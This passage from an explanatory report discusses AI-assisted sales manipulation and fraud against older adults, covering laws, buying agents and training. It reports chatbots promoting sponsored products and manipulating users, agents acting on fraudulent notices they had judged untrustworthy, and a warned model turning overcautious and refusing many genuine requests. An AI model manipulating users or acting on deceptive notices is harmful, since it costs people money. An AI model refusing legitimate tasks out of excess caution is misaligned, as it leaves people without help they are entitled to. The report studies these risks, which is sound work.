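Such rules do not always hold when a business instructs a model to sell or mislead. All five models in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues promoted sponsored titles when told to. The DISARM chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, needed only the researchers' instructions to pursue harmful aims. Manipulation also occurs without such instructions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite DarkBench, which found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. Those models are older than today's, so the current rate may differ.

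Criminals can avoid these rules by using other models. The Senate Aging Committee describes FraudGPT, a model that was built for crime and has no safeguards, which costs $200 a month or $1,700 a year. Other fraud software sells for as little as $20. Safeguards on commercial models may still make fraud more expensive or less convenient, but they cannot prevent it.

The objection is weaker for lawful selling. A bookshop that uses a commercial model has a public name, a contract with the developer, and assets that a court can seize, so it cannot easily switch to a criminal tool. Rules for models may therefore do more to curb biased sales advice than to stop scammers who pose as grandsons.

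### Which laws cover a seller who tells no lies

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies when a system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It could cover a chatbot that targets confused 80-year-olds and persuades them to make ruinous investments, but it is unlikely to cover the assistant that steered a 68-year-old woman towards a detective novel she enjoyed. The Act also covers harm that builds up over time, so years of unsuitable purchases might count, but somebody would have to show that the system exploited the buyer's age.

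Disclosure laws deal with a different problem, which is that people may not know they are talking to an AI. The AI Act requires companies to tell them unless it is obvious. California requires operators of companion chatbots to do the same when a reasonable person could be misled, and New York requires repeated reminders. These laws address Wongbandue's question about whether "Big sis Billie" was real. His case also shows their weakness, because the chat included a notice that soon scrolled off the screen.

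Disclosure seems to do little to counter the selling itself, since the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment had only a weak effect. The laws on AI companions also do not clearly stop an app from using "one more thing" to keep an adult talking when she says goodbye. An early draft of California's law would have restricted features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part.

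Older consumer law may cover more of this than AI law does. The European directive on unfair commercial practices requires sellers to make their commercial purpose clear, and mentions age as a reason some customers need extra protection. A practice can be unfair without causing significant harm if it is likely to make people buy something they would not otherwise have bought. An assistant that hid its sponsors would probably break these rules, but one that labelled them and then praised their products more warmly than others might not.

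A law requiring assistants to describe sponsored and other products even-handedly may be more effective, because the chatbot in the book experiment hardly steered people when it described every book neutrally. Regulators could check compliance using the researchers' method of marking random products as sponsored and counting how often people choose them. None of the laws described here clearly requires even-handed descriptions.

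### Agents that buy for the user

An AI agent could deal with sellers on a customer's behalf. She would tell it what she needs and how much she can spend, and it would read the sales pitches and give her a shortlist. A flattering chatbot could not exploit her loneliness or keep her talking, because she would never interact with it.

But agents can also be fooled. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 196 invented notices that asked for things like passwords or payments. Each false notice had a genuine counterpart. The models first rated how credible a notice was, and then the user asked them to act on it using simulated tools. As with people, recognising a deception did not ensure that the models resisted it. Even when they had rated a notice as untrustworthy, they carried out the harmful action in between 27 and 99 per cent of cases, depending on the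 model.

A short warning beforehand helped four of the five models, but made some of them less useful. Gemini-3.6-Flash took harmful actions on 7 per cent of false notices, down from 29 per cent, but it also completed only 48 per cent of genuine requests, down from 89 per cent. The gap between the two rates shrank from 60 points to 41, so the model had become more reluctant to act without getting better at choosing when to act. Kanaan and colleagues also tried a form of inoculation, with examples of misleading messages and refutations, but it worked no better than the warning.

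These results may exaggerate the danger, because in each case the user had asked the model to act on the notice, and the other four models were small and freely available. Gemini-3.6-Flash was the safest even without a warning. Asking the models for a credibility rating first also reduced the rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average.

An agent that filters contact could be overcautious, like a person who avoids all unknown callers, and miss an urgent medical message without telling anyone. If the agent's owner earns commission from sellers, the agent is effectively another salesperson. A customer who paid for the agent herself would have less reason to worry about this, but would still need a spending limit that the agent could not change.

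### Protecting competent adults without restricting them

Some protections depend on the customer's age. In the United States, brokerage firms may temporarily hold payments from customers aged 65 and over if they reasonably suspect financial exploitation. For younger adults, firms must also believe that an impairment prevents the customer from protecting their own interests. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to restrict the bank account of a person of any age who they reasonably believe is about to pay a fraudster, as a last resort when persuasion has failed.

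The objection to such measures is that adults are entitled to take risks with their own money. A competent woman of 70 may want to back her nephew's restaurant, and a bank would not question a woman of 40 who did the same. Age is also a poor guide to who needs help. Only a minority of the very old people in the Chicago test complied with the fake agency, so restricting everyone of that age would burden many who can look after themselves.

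Refunding fraud victims largely preserves people's freedom to pay whom they like. The British rules also consider a customer's circumstances rather than age alone. Firms cannot refuse a refund for carelessness if a vulnerability, such as illness or bereavement, left the customer less able to avoid the fraud. But firms that expect to pay for fraud have a reason to question more payments. Frontier Economics found more friction in some cases, though little evidence of serious wider harm.

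People can also restrict their own accounts in advance. Under the European rules, a customer could set a low transfer limit while nobody was pressuring her, and a fraudster would then have to keep her convinced until a higher limit took effect. This respects her judgement more than a limit chosen by the bank. The advisory group suggests that people who have repeatedly lost money, or their caregivers, restrict their accounts. Giving caregivers that power is risky, because relatives and carers sometimes steal from the people they look after.

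### Training as a complement, and the risk of blame

The main reason to offer training alongside these measures is that they leave gaps. No bank transfer rule would have returned the $15,000 in cash that Sharon Brightwell gave a courier. Few laws cover an AI assistant that favours one product using only true statements. Several new fraud rules do not take effect until 2027 or later.

Victims also have to know enough to use their rights. Only about half of British victims ask for their money back. They must report a fraud within 13 months, but Frontier Economics cites evidence that investment frauds may take up to 18 months on average to come to light. Some people will therefore lose their right to a refund before they discover the fraud. A lesson on how to report a fraud and claim a refund could help victims even if it did not make them better at spotting fraud.

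The case against emphasising training is that it can make fraud look like the victim's mistake. In a survey of 2,000 adults cited by the advisory group, 83 per cent thought other people were more likely than themselves to be scammed. Respondents described likely victims as elderly, uneducated or gullible. These stereotypes are unfair and may also weaken training, because people who think only gullible people fall for fraud have little reason to attend a lesson.

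Training could also make it harder for fraud victims to get their money back, because they may be blamed for the loss. British customers must pay attention to relevant warnings, and a firm may refuse a refund if someone was grossly careless. A firm could argue that a customer who had taken a fraud course should have known better. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that taking a course does not raise the standard of care expected of a customer.

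Training may also attract attention because it is easier to provide and study. The advisory group focused on messages to consumers partly because many members already used them and had expertise in them, and it called for more public research on other measures. Researchers can assign people to watch a video much more easily than they can assign a country to verify its advertisers, so the larger number of training trials is not evidence that training works better.
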